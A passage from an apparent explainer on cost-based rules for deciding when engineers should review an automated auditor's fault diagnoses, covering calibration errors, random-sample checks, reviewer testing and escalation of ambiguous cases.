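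The calculation leaves out the harm a reviewer can do by rejecting a correct diagnosis. If reviewers rejected 10% of correct diagnoses and each rejection caused a delay that cost $500, reviewing an ordinary diagnosis would save $240 instead of $280. That would not change the decision here, but it could when p is high, because there are then many correct diagnoses to reject and few wrong ones to catch.

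The rule fails if p is poorly calibrated. Suppose an auditor states 95% confidence in every diagnosis but is right only 80% of the time. The team would skip every review. Over 100 diagnoses, it would save $15,000 in review costs but incur $28,000 in losses that the reviews would have prevented. If an auditor understates its confidence, engineers review diagnoses that are almost always right.

After correcting the average, a team can save more by also telling easy diagnoses from hard ones. Suppose 50 of the 100 diagnoses are easy cases that are right 99% of the time, and the other 50 are hard cases that are right 61% of the time. If the team assigns every diagnosis an 80% chance of being right, the rule sends all 100 to review, for a net saving of $13,000. If the team can tell the two groups apart, it reviews only the 50 hard cases, for a net saving of $19,800.

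A team can estimate p from confirmed outcomes, grouped by the type of fault and the evidence available. It must keep reviewing a random sample of the diagnoses it would normally accept without review, because otherwise it won't find out if they become less reliable. The sample has to be fairly large. If 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses are right, the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, and the lower end is at the break-even point in this example.

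The team should check the other numbers too. To estimate r, it can occasionally insert diagnoses it knows are wrong into the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch. The reviewers should agree to this beforehand, and the test should stop before anyone acts on a false diagnosis.

In some cases p has no clear meaning. If nobody has decided whether the pipeline should drop missing ages or fill them in, two competent engineers can disagree about whether a fault exists. A high confidence score from the auditor doesn't resolve the disagreement, so the question should go to whoever is responsible for the model's purpose, regardless of the formula's result.
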